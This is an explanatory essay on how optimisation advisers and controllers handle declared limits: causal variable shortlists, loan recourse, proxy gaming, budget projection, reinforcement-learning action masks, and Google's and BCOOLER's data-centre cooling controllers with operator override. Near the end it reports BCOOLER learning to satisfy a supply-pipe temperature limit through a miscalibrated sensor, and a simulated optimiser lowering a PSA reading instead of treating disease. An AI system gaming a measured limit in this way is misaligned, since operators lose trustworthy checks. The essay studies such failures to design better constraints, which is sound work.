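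The same work includes a three-variable graph that shows what happens when a variable comes off the list. Arrows run from X₁ to X₂ and from X₂ to Y, and a hidden factor U affects both X₁ and Y. One could read X₁ as a drug, X₂ as a patient's blood pressure, Y as recovery, and U as some trait that influences both the prescription and the recovery. Every variable is 0 or 1:

- U is 1 for 40% of patients.
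- X₁ equals U, except that chance flips it a quarter of the time.
- X₂ equals X₁, again flipped a quarter of the time.
- Y is 1 when X₂ and U differ and 0 when they match, flipped a quarter of the time.

These are the average values of Y:

| Intervention | Average of Y |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4375 |
| Set X₁ to 0 | 0.475 |
| Set X₁ to 1 | 0.525 |
| Set X₂ to 0 | 0.45 |
| Set X₂ to 1 | 0.55 |

If the adviser can set both variables, it never needs to set X₁. Setting X₁ to 1 makes X₂ equal 1 for three-quarters of patients and 0 for the rest, so the average outcome is 0.75 × 0.55 + 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.525. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so setting X₂ directly to its better value always does at least as well. Setting both variables gives the same result as setting X₂ alone. This holds for any equations that fit the graph, so the adviser can drop X₁ before running any trials.

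Doing nothing comes last in the table but stays on the shortlist because it would be the best option under other equations. Suppose that patients recover exactly when X₂ matches U, and that doctors' prescriptions already make it match for everyone. Then all patients recover if the adviser does nothing. If the adviser fixed X₂ at a single value, at most 60% would recover, those whose U is 0.

The shortlist is therefore "do nothing" and "set X₂". Suppose that nobody can set X₂ directly, as with blood pressure. If the adviser crosses X₂ off the shortlist, only "do nothing" remains, with an average of 0.4375. But X₁ was left off the shortlist only because setting X₂ was always at least as good. Without X₂, the best permitted intervention is setting X₁ to 1, which yields an average of 0.525.

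Applying the declaration before making the shortlist avoids this mistake. The analyst removes X₂ from the graph, draws an arrow directly from X₁ to Y, keeps the hidden link between them, and repeats the analysis. The new shortlist is "do nothing" and "set X₁". Advisers that rank variables before applying the declaration risk the same mistake. COAST, the drug-research adviser described earlier, ranks genes by influence, so a laboratory that removed genes from the finished ranking might miss good substitutes that the ranking had left out.

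Barring X₂ also does little to keep it from changing. X₂ equals 1 for 47.5% of patients without any intervention and for 75% under the best permitted one. The drug is presumably meant to change blood pressure, so here the change is welcome. It is a problem when someone barred a variable to protect it, because the search may act on that variable's causes instead. If the greenhouse adviser were meant to keep the air dry and could no longer use the dehumidifier, it would have more reason to propose turning up the heating.

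A barred variable can still provide useful information. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) points out that non-manipulable variables may strongly influence both the reward and the effects of the permitted interventions, and lets the learner observe some of them before it chooses an intervention. A laboratory may also be able to control a biological variable that no doctor can set in a patient, and in some causal graphs the results of those experiments show what a permitted treatment would do.

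### When a variable does not match an action

Declaring a variable controllable assumes that a person or machine can change it separately from the others. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) objects that a model's variables are recorded features, and that a change in a feature may not correspond to any single action. Someone who needs to reduce their total credit can cancel a card. But someone who needs a higher income can look for a new job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and these affect other features differently.

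Their main illustration is a lender that considers income and time in the current job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of dollars to four times their years in the job, and approves scores of 70 or more. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 62, so an adviser that considers each feature separately recommends earning $8,000 more. She takes a new job that pays $10,000 more, but her years in the job return to zero and her score falls to 60. If she had stayed another year and received a $4,000 raise, she would have scored 54 + 16 = 70 and got the loan.

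A recommendation to "raise income by $8,000" can pass every check on a declared action set, because the checks apply to features, not to the actions that would change them. Even age, which Karimi and colleagues treat as actionable in the upward direction, stands for the action of waiting, which changes many other things too.

A proposed change may also not correspond to any action. In one demonstration, Aglietti and colleagues look for ways to increase the growth of coral reefs off Bermuda, using a simulator they fitted to 50 observations. They treat five properties of the water as manipulable, up to three at a time. The best proposal sets aragonite saturation (a measure of how readily the mineral in coral skeletons forms) to 2, alkalinity to 2,550 and dissolved inorganic carbon to 1,950, each at one end of its range.

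It is hard to see how anyone would set alkalinity, dissolved carbon and saturation on a living reef. They are also chemically linked, since saturation rises with alkalinity and falls with dissolved carbon. Ordinary seawater with that much alkalinity and that little carbon would have a saturation well above 2, so the three settings contradict one another. The demonstration is only meant to test the search, and it does that well enough. But every value is within its range, so the contradictory settings would pass a check against the declaration.

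Karimi and colleagues accept that one action can change several variables at once, and leave modelling such actions to later work. A declared action set can handle them by listing actions instead of features. "Take the new job" would be a single entry that adds $10,000 to income and removes three years of employment. Msaad and colleagues' greenhouse controller already works this way, since it sets heating power instead of temperature. This seems to answer the objection for a machine, because its actuators are known and the list of them is short.

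Declaring the controllable variables in advance is only a partial answer when the advice is for people. Barocas and colleagues doubt that anyone can identify all the constraints on people's actions beforehand. An adviser that works only from features will also fail to account for time. Suppose an applicant could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in her job for six more months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, she should just wait. If she needs the money now and can change jobs at once, raising her income may be the better option.

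### Moving a proxy without moving what it measures

The loan applicant could also borrow $5,000 from a relative. Her balance rises to $30,000, the lender's total reaches $225,000, and she gets the loan. She is no better at repaying debts than before, and she now owes her relative $5,000 as well. The lender uses the balance as a proxy for reliable repayment because it is easy to record and the two usually go together. In a causal graph, steady saving leads to both a high balance and reliable repayment, but the arrow from balance to repayment is weak or missing. Raising the balance directly therefore changes the lender's prediction but has little or no effect on the repayment risk.

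Barocas and colleagues regard such gaming as a special case of the gap between features and actions. The lender expects people to raise their balance by saving, but they can also borrow from family, which Karimi and colleagues use as an example of an intervention on the balance. Whether a proposal to borrow is unwanted depends on whom the adviser works for, since the applicant gets what she asked for.

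Machines can do the same without intending to deceive. If the greenhouse thermometer hangs beside a heater, running that heater raises the reading by 3 °C while most of the plants stay cold.

One reply, from Barocas and colleagues, is to build the model only from features that directly cause the outcome, so that changing a feature also changes the outcome. They consider this the only way to ensure that a recommended change is possible, prevent gaming and account for links between features. This is demanding because a lender would have to give up proxies that predict well and find out what makes people repay.

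An easier fix is to make the proxy mutable but non-actionable. The adviser then can't propose changing the balance directly and has to propose changes to its causes, so it recommends the $10,000 raise, which improves both the balance and the applicant's finances. This limits only what the adviser proposes, and the applicant can still borrow from her relative. The fix also fails if a permitted cause changes the proxy without changing what it is meant to measure, as the heater beside the thermometer does. In that case, the grower needs a second thermometer among the plants.

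Choosing the right controllable variables doesn't help if the objective is a proxy. Aglietti and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated medical problem, where the optimiser sets a patient's use of aspirin and statins to minimise PSA, a blood protein that doctors measure to screen for prostate cancer. The best intervention was no aspirin and the maximum amount of statin. A drug might lower PSA without affecting a tumour, and the optimiser would score that as a success. The lower reading could also do harm if it led a doctor to miss the cancer. A patient can take either drug, so the list of controllable variables is sound, and the objective is what has to be corrected.

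## Directions, ranges and joint limits

In the simulated prostate study, the best proposal put aspirin at the bottom of its range and statin at the top, so whoever chose those ranges had in effect chosen the doses. Optimisers often stop at a limit, so the exact wording of a limit and how the software applies it both matter.

### Kinds of limit

For an adviser that makes a single proposal, it is enough to declare one direction and one range per variable, measured from present values. If the adviser makes a proposal every week, present values keep changing, so the declaration has to specify what each limit refers to. Let x₀ be a variable's starting value and a₁, a₂, … the weekly changes to it.

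| Limit | Condition in week k | Greenhouse example |
|---|---|---|
| Step limit | −s ≤ aₖ ≤ s | Feed changes by at most 0.5 g/L in a week |
| Range around a baseline | l ≤ a₁ + … + aₖ ≤ u | Feed never ends up more than 1 g/L above its starting strength |
| Range of levels | L ≤ x₀ + a₁ + … + aₖ ≤ U | The thermostat stays between 15 and 24 °C |
| State-dependent limit | aₖ ≤ u(x), where x is the present state | Feed may rise by 0.5 g/L after a clean drain test, and otherwise not at all |
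| Joint limit | a total over several variables is at most B | Heating and feed together cost at most €8 a week more |

The grower who approved another 0.5 g/L of feed every week for twenty weeks had, in effect, only a step limit. A range of 1 g/L either side of the starting strength would have stopped the increases after two weeks.

A permitted direction needs a reference point too. "Temperature may only rise" can mean that the temperature never falls below its starting value, which lets the adviser raise it by 2 °C in April and lower it by 1 °C in May. It can also mean that no single change is negative, so the adviser can never undo an increase. The second reading suits a variable like educational attainment, since a person who has earned a doctorate doesn't go back to not having one, but it is a bad rule for a thermostat, which may need to be turned down again.

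A state-dependent limit is still an action limit if the adviser can measure the state before making a proposal. The drain test in the table is a past measurement, so checking the limit takes no forecast. *Excluding the Irrelevant*, a 2024 reinforcement learning paper by Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, gives the example of ruling out sharp steering at high speed, a limit an engineer can work out in advance. When the limit exists for safety, the permitted actions may differ in every state, and Stolz and colleagues warn that computing them can be a major challenge.

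### A budget for the greenhouse

Suppose each degree of warming costs €2 a week, each extra gram of fertiliser per litre costs €8, and the grower will spend at most €8 a week more than she does now. The joint limit is

2t + 8f ≤ 8.

The adviser's earlier proposal, t = 3 and f = 0.5, costs 6 + 4 = €10, which is now over budget. The budget removes only 1/36 of the area inside the two ranges, but the removed corner contains the highest score.

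One way to replace the proposal is to search again within the limits. Warming adds 4/2 = 2 kg per euro and feed adds 10/8 = 1.25 kg per euro, so warming comes first in the best plan. Three degrees of warming cost €6, and the remaining €2 buys 0.25 g/L of feed. The predicted gain is 12 + 2.5 = 14.5 kg.

Another is projection, which moves the proposal to the nearest permitted point. The shortest path from (3, 0.5) to the line 2t + 8f = 8 is perpendicular to the line, so it runs along the vector (2, 8). The proposal is €2 over budget, so the step is 2/(2² + 8²) = 1/34 of that vector. Temperature falls by 2/34 and feed by 8/34, which gives t ≈ 2.94 and f ≈ 0.26, for a gain of about 14.4 kg.

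The software could also scale both changes back by the same factor. Multiplying them by 8/10 gives t = 2.4 and f = 0.4, for a gain of 13.6 kg.

"Nearest" also depends on the units. If the software records feed in tenths of a gram, a change of 0.1 g/L counts the same as a change of 1 °C. Projection then cuts mostly temperature and gives t ≈ 2.14 and f ≈ 0.47, although nothing about the greenhouse has changed. The last column below accounts for the runoff by using the true value, 4t − 5f.

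| Method | t (°C) | f (g/L) | Predicted gain (kg) | True value (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 3 | 0.5 | 17 | 9.5 |
| Search inside the limits | 3 | 0.25 | 14.5 | 10.75 |
| Project, feed in grams | 2.94 | 0.26 | 14.4 | 10.4 |
| Project, feed in tenths of a gram | 2.14 | 0.47 | 13.2 | 6.2 |
| Scale back | 2.4 | 0.4 | 13.6 | 7.6 |

All four replacements cost exactly €8 and would pass a check against the declaration. Their predicted gains differ by only 1.3 kg, but their true values range from 6.2 to 10.75 kg. A programmer who chooses the method is therefore also choosing the recommendation, even if they treat the choice as a technical detail.

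Any separate ranges for t and f that keep the grower within her €8 budget also forbid some combinations she can afford. For example, she could cap t at 3 and f at 0.25, or t at 2 and f at 0.5, but either choice would exclude combinations that the other allows. The problem was worse for a simulated two-rotor drone, whose rotation depends on the difference between its rotors and whose climb depends on their sum. When Stolz and colleagues allowed only separate ranges, their calculation of a safe set often had no solution.

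### Why the answer lies on a limit

If the score is a weighted sum and each variable has only a range, some best proposal always puts every variable at one end of its range. Ustun and colleagues show this in the course of another proof. The score is a sum of separate terms wᵢaᵢ, so the search can maximise each term by itself. It picks the upper bound uᵢ if the weight wᵢ is positive and the lower bound lᵢ if it is negative:

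max Σ wᵢaᵢ = Σ wᵢuᵢ (over positive wᵢ) + Σ wᵢlᵢ (over negative wᵢ).

Without the budget, the world model therefore contributes only the signs. The greenhouse adviser would propose t = 3, the grower's figure, whether a degree of warming added 4 kg, 0.1 kg or 400 kg. With the budget, the model also determines which variable gets the money first. The adviser proposes t = 3 and f = 0.25 if a degree adds more than 2.5 kg, and t = 2 and f = 0.5 if it adds less.

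A cap therefore works as a setting. If a grower declares a cap of 3 °C because that is the most she would tolerate in a cold spell, she will get 3 °C every week, so she should declare a figure she would accept all season.

Not every search ends this way. With the curved score from earlier, 10f − 5f², the search stops at f = 1. In recourse, the search usually looks for the easiest sufficient change, so it tends to stop close to the point where the decision flips. The lender's threshold therefore largely determines the advice.

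### Building the limits into the search

Ustun and colleagues write the limits into the search, so that it never considers a forbidden proposal. They use an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. For each feature that a person can change, the software lists the permitted changes, such as raises of $10,000 and $25,000. Each entry has a switch, v, which is 1 if the plan includes that change and 0 if it doesn't. Each feature also has a switch, u, which is 1 if the feature stays as it is. A solver then looks for the cheapest plan that meets these conditions:

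- for each feature, u and all the v's add up to 1, so the plan picks exactly one change or none;
- the change aⱼ equals the listed change whose switch is on;
- the weighted sum Σ wⱼaⱼ is at least as large as the person's shortfall.

Directions and ranges need no extra conditions, because the software leaves forbidden changes off each feature's list of allowed changes. An immutable feature has no list. Joint limits do need extra conditions. For example, Σ(1 − uⱼ) ≤ 1 over a group of features allows at most one of them to change.

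Take the loan applicant from the previous section, whose salary plus five times her balance falls $25,000 short, and ignore the effect of a raise on her savings, as this method does. Suppose she could get a raise of $10,000 or $25,000, which would move her up 8 or 20 percentiles among all applicants, and could add $3,000 or $5,000 to her balance, which would move her up 9 or 14. The smaller raise and the smaller addition to her balance together close the gap exactly (10,000 + 5 × 3,000). If the method minimizes the largest percentile shift, it chooses this combination, whose largest shift is 9. If it minimizes the sum of the shifts, it chooses the $5,000 addition alone, because 14 is less than the combination's 17. It also chooses the $5,000 addition if only one feature may change.

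Ustun and colleagues propose a cost function based on the largest shift for auditing a model, and one based on a sum for advising people. The sum uses logarithms to give more weight to changes near the top of the scale, so moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts over six times as much as moving from the 50th to the 55th. The software can also produce several plans by excluding each combination of features it has already found and solving again. This gives the applicant a choice and reduces the cost function's influence over what she does.

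In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the best plan or prove that none existed. Short lists are enough for this proof if each feature has only a range, because the highest reachable score is then at the ends of the ranges, and the lists need only include both ends. With a budget, short lists can give the wrong answer. If the greenhouse lists offered only t = 0 or 3 and f = −1, 0 or 0.5, the best plan within budget would gain 12 kg, and the solver would wrongly report that 14 kg was out of reach.

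### Blocking forbidden steps

Many optimisers work in small steps. At each step they compute the gradient, the rate at which the score changes with each variable, and move every variable a little in the direction that improves the score. Furman, Wielopolski and colleagues (2024, *Unifying Perspectives*) enforce directions by editing the gradient before each step, setting a variable's entry to zero if the variable is immutable or if the step would move it in a forbidden direction.

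A test on home-equity credit applications allowed changes to five of the 23 features. The number of accounts in good standing could only rise, three measures of debt could only fall, and the number of instalment loans with a balance could move either way.

The method is easy to get wrong. For a variable that may only rise, the paper's formula sets negative gradients to zero, which is correct for software that adds the gradient to the variable. Software that minimises a loss normally subtracts the gradient, so the same formula would let the variable fall but never rise.

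Zeroing can also be stricter than the declaration. Suppose feed, f, may only rise, the score is 10f − 5f², and each step is 0.15 times the gradient. The first step goes from f = 0 to f = 1.5, past the peak at f = 1. The next step would lower f, so zeroing blocks it. The search stays at f = 1.5, with a score of 3.75 instead of 5, even though the declaration allows f = 1, which is still above the starting value.

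Setting gradients to zero does not enforce ranges or budgets, which need a separate correction. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that their approach also can't handle categorical variables, such as type of employment, because these have no gradient.

### Masks for learned policies

A reinforcement-learning agent usually draws its actions at random from a probability distribution, and training shifts the distribution towards actions that earn more reward. In *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) warn that projecting these actions can turn many forbidden ones into the same permitted one. If the cap on feed is 0.5, then 0.6 and 6 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the agent can't learn from the reward that 0.6 was closer to the cap.

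A mask avoids this by changing the actions that the agent can choose. *Excluding the Irrelevant* tests three masks. The ray mask moves each action towards the centre c of the permitted set:

a′ = c + (r/R)(a − c).

Here R is the distance from c, in the direction of a, to the edge of the full action space, and r is the distance in the same direction to the edge of the permitted set. In the greenhouse example, suppose the two ranges define the full action space and their midpoint, t = 1.5 and f = −0.25, is the centre. The line from the centre to the action (3, 0.5) crosses the budget limit 7/9 of the way along, so the mask changes that action to t ≈ 2.67 and f ≈ 0.33, with a predicted gain of 14.0 kg.

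The mask also shrinks actions that were already permitted, so it would be an odd way to repair a finished proposal. But an agent that trains with the mask can adapt to it. Different actions remain different after masking, and the mask leaves the best plan, t = 3 and f = 0.25, unchanged, so the agent can still learn to choose it.

With the generator mask, the agent picks several numbers between −1 and 1, and a formula converts them into an action that is always permitted. This method requires a permitted set with flat sides that is symmetric about its centre. The greenhouse budget cuts off only one corner of a rectangle, so the permitted set is not symmetric, and an engineer would have to use a smaller symmetric shape that excludes some permitted proposals. The distributional mask truncates the agent's distribution by setting the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scaling up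 the rest.

In one test, Stolz and colleagues limited the combined power of a simulated walking robot's six motors. More than 92% of the actions within the motors' separate ranges broke this joint limit. These were the average returns, the total reward the robot earned per run:

| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| End the run at any violation | 1 |
| Replace a forbidden action with a random permitted one | 235 |
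| Generator mask | 1,444 |
| Ray mask | 1,942 |

Returns varied widely between runs. An agent without the power limit did slightly better than the one with the ray mask, but it broke the limit almost all the time. Computation took about 170 times as long with the distributional mask as with no mask, so the researchers left that mask out of this test. On two drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so their large advantage on the walking task may not carry over to other problems.

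Truncation can give the same result as projection when software uses the agent's most probable action, as it often does after training. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff note that if the agent's distribution is a bell curve centred outside the permitted range, the most probable permitted action is the nearest end of the range. With several independent variables, it is the permitted point nearest to the centre of the distribution, with distance measured in standard deviations. If the greenhouse agent's distribution were centred on the old proposal, with standard deviations of 1 °C and 0.1 g/L, the result would be t ≈ 2.14 and f ≈ 0.47, the same as projecting with feed measured in tenths of a gram. The agent would cut temperature most because its distribution is widest for that variable.

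### Checking after the search

The simplest method is to run the search unchanged and reject any proposal that breaks a limit. If the greenhouse adviser gives only its top-ranked proposal, a rejection leaves the grower without a plan, but if it gives a ranked list, the checker can go down the list until it finds a permitted one. When temperature changes in steps of half a degree and feed in steps of a quarter gram, the first two candidates, with gains of 17 and 15 kg, are over budget. The third, t = 3 and f = 0.25, is the best permitted plan.

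For an agent that draws actions at random, rejection means drawing again until an action passes. If a draw passes with probability p, this takes 1/p draws on average, which is about 12 when p is 8% and a million when p is one in a million. Stolz and colleagues therefore stop after a set number of failures, 100 in their timing tests, and switch to a random walk inside the permitted set. The walk is slower for a typical draw, but its running time has a guaranteed bound if the set is convex and not too elongated. For irregular sets, they suggest using one action known to be permitted, which biases the agent towards that action.

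A separate checker is worth having even if the search already enforces the limits. It needs only the proposal, the declaration and any current measurements the limits refer to, and it would immediately catch a reversed sign in the gradient rule.

### Soft limits and large predicted gains

The methods so far enforce hard limits. Under a soft limit, a large enough predicted gain can exceed the penalty. Ignoring the budget, suppose the grower replaces her cap on feed with a penalty of 12 points for each g/L above 0.5. Each extra g/L adds 10 kg to the predicted yield, for a net change of −2, so the adviser stays at 0.5.

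Now suppose refitting the world model to new data raises the estimate from 10 to 13 kg per gram. Each extra gram is then worth +1, so the search proposes the most the pump can deliver, say 5 g/L. A 30% change in one estimate has made the proposed increase ten times as large. A hard limit would have kept it at 0.5 g/L under either estimate.

A flat penalty fails differently, because it deters small violations, which might have been harmless, but not the largest one. Suppose that any violation loses 20 points, whatever its size, and the estimate is back at 10. Staying at the cap scores 17, and exceeding it slightly scores about −3, but 5 g/L scores 12 + 50 − 20 = 42. The penalty would have to exceed 45 points to make staying at the cap the best option.

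In *CARE* (Rasouli and Yu, 2021), users write rules for recourse, such as "age may not fall" or "balance stays between $5,000 and $10,000", and give each one an importance. Each broken rule adds a flat penalty equal to its importance. Rasouli and Yu weight the rules because some matter more than others. For example, an applicant might accept a balance outside the range, but can't change race. This is a good reason to make the balance limit soft, but for race a hard limit would be simpler and safer than a high weight.

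CARE treats the penalty as one of several objectives instead of adding it to a single score. It keeps a proposal unless an alternative is better on one objective and no worse on the others. A proposal that breaks a rule can therefore be kept because, for example, it requires smaller changes. On an income dataset, including this objective reduced the average number of broken rules per proposal from 0.31 to 0.06.

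### When no permitted proposal works

Hard limits can leave the adviser with nothing to propose, which soft limits never do. Suppose the greenhouse thermostat is at 12 °C, the declaration allows steps of at most 1 °C, and the grower now declares a minimum of 15 °C. No next setting satisfies both rules, and even leaving the thermostat at 12 °C breaks the minimum. Contradictory limits also came up in the trials on live cooling plants, which the next section covers.

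More often, some proposals are permitted but none achieves the goal. Ustun and colleagues prove that a single immutable feature can do this to a person. Suppose a lender looks at d yes-or-no features that applicants can change, each scored 1 or 0, and one that they can't, z. It approves anyone for whom

x₁ + … + x_d + αz ≥ d,

where α is less than −1. Someone with z = 0 can qualify by getting every changeable feature to 1. Someone with z = 1 can reach at most d + α, which is less than d − 1, and so never qualifies. With three changeable features and α = −2, that person's best possible score is 1, and the lender requires 3.

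The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't show how often. In an experiment with the records of 30,000 credit-card customers, Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models, favoring the use of few features more strongly each time. The models' error rates hardly differed. The models that used many features left everyone a way to change the decision, while others dropped features that people could have changed and left some people with no way to change it.

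To find the cause, the researchers ran the audit twice for a suspect feature, once treating it as fixed and once as changeable. This identified a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with one that records a *recent* default, which can clear with time. The lender's model needed changing, since the person's declared action set was accurate.

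Limiting the permitted changes, even for a good reason, can leave some people unable to change the decision. Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, separate features that improve the real outcome, such as education, from those that only change the prediction, such as social media presence. They prove that some people can change the decision only if they are allowed to change both kinds of feature.

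In the model, nobody makes a change that takes more than 2 units of effort. If all features are equally hard to change, the effort needed is the person's shortfall divided by the square root of the sum of the squared weights of the features they may change. Suppose education has weight 3, social media has weight 4, and the shortfall is 7.5. Changing both takes 7.5/5 = 1.5 units, which is within the limit, but changing education alone takes 7.5/3 = 2.5 units, which is over it.

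### What the adviser should report

An adviser should distinguish between proving that no permitted proposal works and failing to find one that does. For a linear model, the integer program can prove that none works. For other models, Ustun and colleagues say that a linear approximation around the person's present situation may find a workable change, but can't prove that there is none. An applicant who reads "no action can change this decision" may give up, so the software should display that message only when it has a proof.

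Advice should also state the conditions under which it works. An applicant who follows a plan may still be refused if she changes another feature in the meantime, for example by opening a new credit card. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or recommending slightly more change than the minimum.

If a machine carries out the proposals, the declaration should name a fallback, such as keeping the last permitted setting and alerting the grower. An error message alone is not enough, because the heating has to be at some setting overnight.

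The report can also identify the limits responsible. Suppose the grower asks for a gain of at least 16 kg. Within her limits the most she can get is 14.5 kg, so the adviser could report that and then relax each limit in turn:

- Raising the budget from €8 to €9.20 would allow t = 3 and f = 0.4, for a gain of 16 kg.
- Raising the temperature cap from 3 to 4 °C would allow t = 4 and f = 0, also for a gain of 16 kg.
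- Raising the cap on feed would not help.

This is more useful than a bare refusal, but it also in effect advises the grower to loosen the limits, and the predicted benefits come from a model that ignores runoff. The grower's true benefit is 4t − 5f, so the larger budget would reduce it from 10.75 to 10 kg. The higher temperature cap would raise it to 16 kg if the fourth degree helps the plants as much as the first three. The adviser predicts equal benefits from the two changes, so the grower would have to know about the drains to choose between them.

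## Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

Instead of capping temperature to protect her seedlings from dry air, the grower could declare that humidity must not fall below 66%. This is an outcome limit, so it protects the seedlings only if the adviser predicts humidity correctly.

### The difference in symbols

Let a be a proposal, x the present state as the sensors measure it, and y the outcome. An action limit has the form g(a, x) ≤ 0. The adviser has both a and x before anyone acts, so a program can calculate g and reject every proposal that breaks the limit.

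An outcome limit has the form h(y) ≤ 0, where y is the outcome. The outcome has not happened yet when the adviser considers an action a, so the adviser checks h(M(a)) ≤ 0 instead, where M(a) is the outcome predicted by the world model M. This check gives the right answer only if the predicted and actual outcomes fall on the same side of the limit.

Suppose humidity is 70% and the model uses the earlier figure of a 2-point fall per degree of warming. A floor of 66% then permits a rise of up to 2 °C. If the true fall is 3 points per degree, that rise lowers humidity to 64%, even though the proposal passed the check. The grower could add a margin by assuming a fall of 2.5 points per degree, which would limit the proposed rise to 1.6 °C. Humidity would then fall to 65.2%, closer to the floor but still below it.

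An action limit of 2 °C would hold whatever the true figure was, but it guarantees only the thermostat setting, and the air would still end up at 64%. An outcome limit also adapts to conditions. On a day that starts at 72% humidity, the floor permits the full 3 °C if the model is right, while the fixed limit still permits only 2 °C.

### From advice to direct control at Google

Google's data centres moved from advice that people carried out to control by software. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe the advisory version. They trained one group of neural networks on past sensor data to predict energy efficiency, and others to predict temperature and pressure over the next hour. They used the temperature and pressure forecasts to check that a recommendation would keep the plant within its operating limits. Because these limits applied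 to outcomes, the check relied on the networks being right. Operators then vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

Evans and Gao reported a 40% cut in cooling energy. Their graph of a typical test day shows efficiency improving while the recommendations were on and worsening when they were off. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) reports that other researchers later criticised the claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

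The operators found that following the advice took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that by 2018, Google had let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, discarded those it had little confidence in, and picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use that met its limits. It checked that action against a list of limits from the operators. The data centre's local control system then checked the action against its own list.

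A second check is most useful when its list of limits comes from a different source than the first. Suppose the greenhouse grower types 5 g/L instead of 0.5 g/L as the cap on feed. A second checker that copies her list will also accept 5 g/L, but a pump with a built-in maximum of 1 g/L will not.

Neither layer fully replaces an operator who reads each proposal, because a person can object for a reason that nobody wrote down. Google's operators could still take back control at any time. The software also monitored the plant continuously and handed over to a neutral state if it broke a safety limit. Monitoring measures outcomes instead of predicting them, so it works even when a forecast is wrong, but it responds only after something has gone wrong. That delay is acceptable for a room that warms slowly and can be cooled again, but not for irreversible damage.

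Gamble and Gao kept the system within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings. Efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better nine months later. Because the baseline is historical, changes in load or equipment could explain part of the gain. The post gives no figures for how often either check rejected an action.

### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

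*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a related system, BCOOLER, in much more detail. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane, which provides building management systems. The two test sites were a university and a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

BCOOLER controlled the plants that chill water for cooling. It had 12 kinds of setting to choose, such as the water temperature of each chiller and the number of pumps to run, and it made a decision every five minutes:

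1. It generates combinations of settings, most of them close to the present ones, and drops any that break an action limit. Even a coarse grid would contain about 10 million combinations without these limits. With them, about 100,000 remain.
2. Ten neural networks predict the results of each remaining combination over the next 15 minutes. They predict average energy use and the highest or lowest value that each limited sensor reading will reach.
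3. It discards combinations that might break an outcome limit. For an upper limit u, a combination survives only if μ + σ ≤ u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation.
4. It usually picks the survivor with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding one standard deviation to penalise uncertainty. In 5% of decisions it explores instead, drawing a survivor at random with a preference for low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.

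The building's own control system then runs its safety checks and can change the action before passing it to the equipment.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction for some combination is 44.6 °F. If the standard deviation is 0.3 °F, the adjusted figure is 44.9 °F and BCOOLER keeps the combination. If it is 0.6 °F, the adjusted figure is 45.2 °F and BCOOLER discards it.

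Even with this margin, a combination exactly at the adjusted limit would exceed 45 °F about one time in six if prediction errors followed a bell curve with that standard deviation. The standard deviation also measures only how much the ten networks' predictions differ from each other. The networks have the same design and training data, so their predictions can be close together and all wrong.

A more basic fault in early versions was that the networks' forecasts often did not depend on the proposed settings. The plant's old rule-based controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict its records well from weather and load alone. An outcome limit is then useless for choosing between actions, because every combination of settings gets nearly the same forecast and they all pass or fail together.

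Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the change in the forecast with what engineers expected. Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed it. They improved the networks' predictions of what each action would do by giving them fewer inputs and training them only on data from BCOOLER's own, more varied decisions, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much data. These changes sometimes raised overall prediction error, a tradeoff they accepted.

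Luo and colleagues wrote rules to set the number of chillers running instead of leaving that decision to the networks. To limit wear, the chillers could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so turning one off safely required a two-hour forecast of cooling demand. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The number of chillers was also the setting that simulated agents had reduced to zero whenever they could.

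In another case, an outcome limit worked better than an action limit would have. At times a chiller's own thermometer read 2 °F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the 45 °F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to save energy by setting the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the pipe. A 45 °F cap on the chiller setting would have prevented this. But an outcome limit applied this way only limits a sensor reading, so if the pipe's thermometer was the faulty one, the water was really at 47 °F.

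### The trials on two sites

Luo and colleagues, Trane and the building managers drew up 59 action limits and 24 outcome limits. The action limits had to hold without exception, but small breaches of the outcome limits were tolerable. Treating the outcome limits as soft would have required a penalty for breaches, which the researchers struggled to set. They also could not guarantee that future readings would stay within hard limits. They settled for a filter that works if the predictions of those readings are right.

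The limits were difficult to write down because a manager could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, and control then went back to the old controller. The researchers also found that the old controller had taken some sensible actions that the limits prevented BCOOLER from taking, so they worked with Trane to relax those limits.

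At each site, BCOOLER and the old controller ran the plant on alternate days for three months. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover and compared hours that had similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Because the controllers alternated days, this is much stronger evidence of savings than Google's comparison with its own past.

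BCOOLER met the outcome limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller did. Both controllers broke some limits that were too tight. Comparing the two is useful because a raw count of violations would have made BCOOLER look worse than the old controller for reasons unrelated to its decisions.

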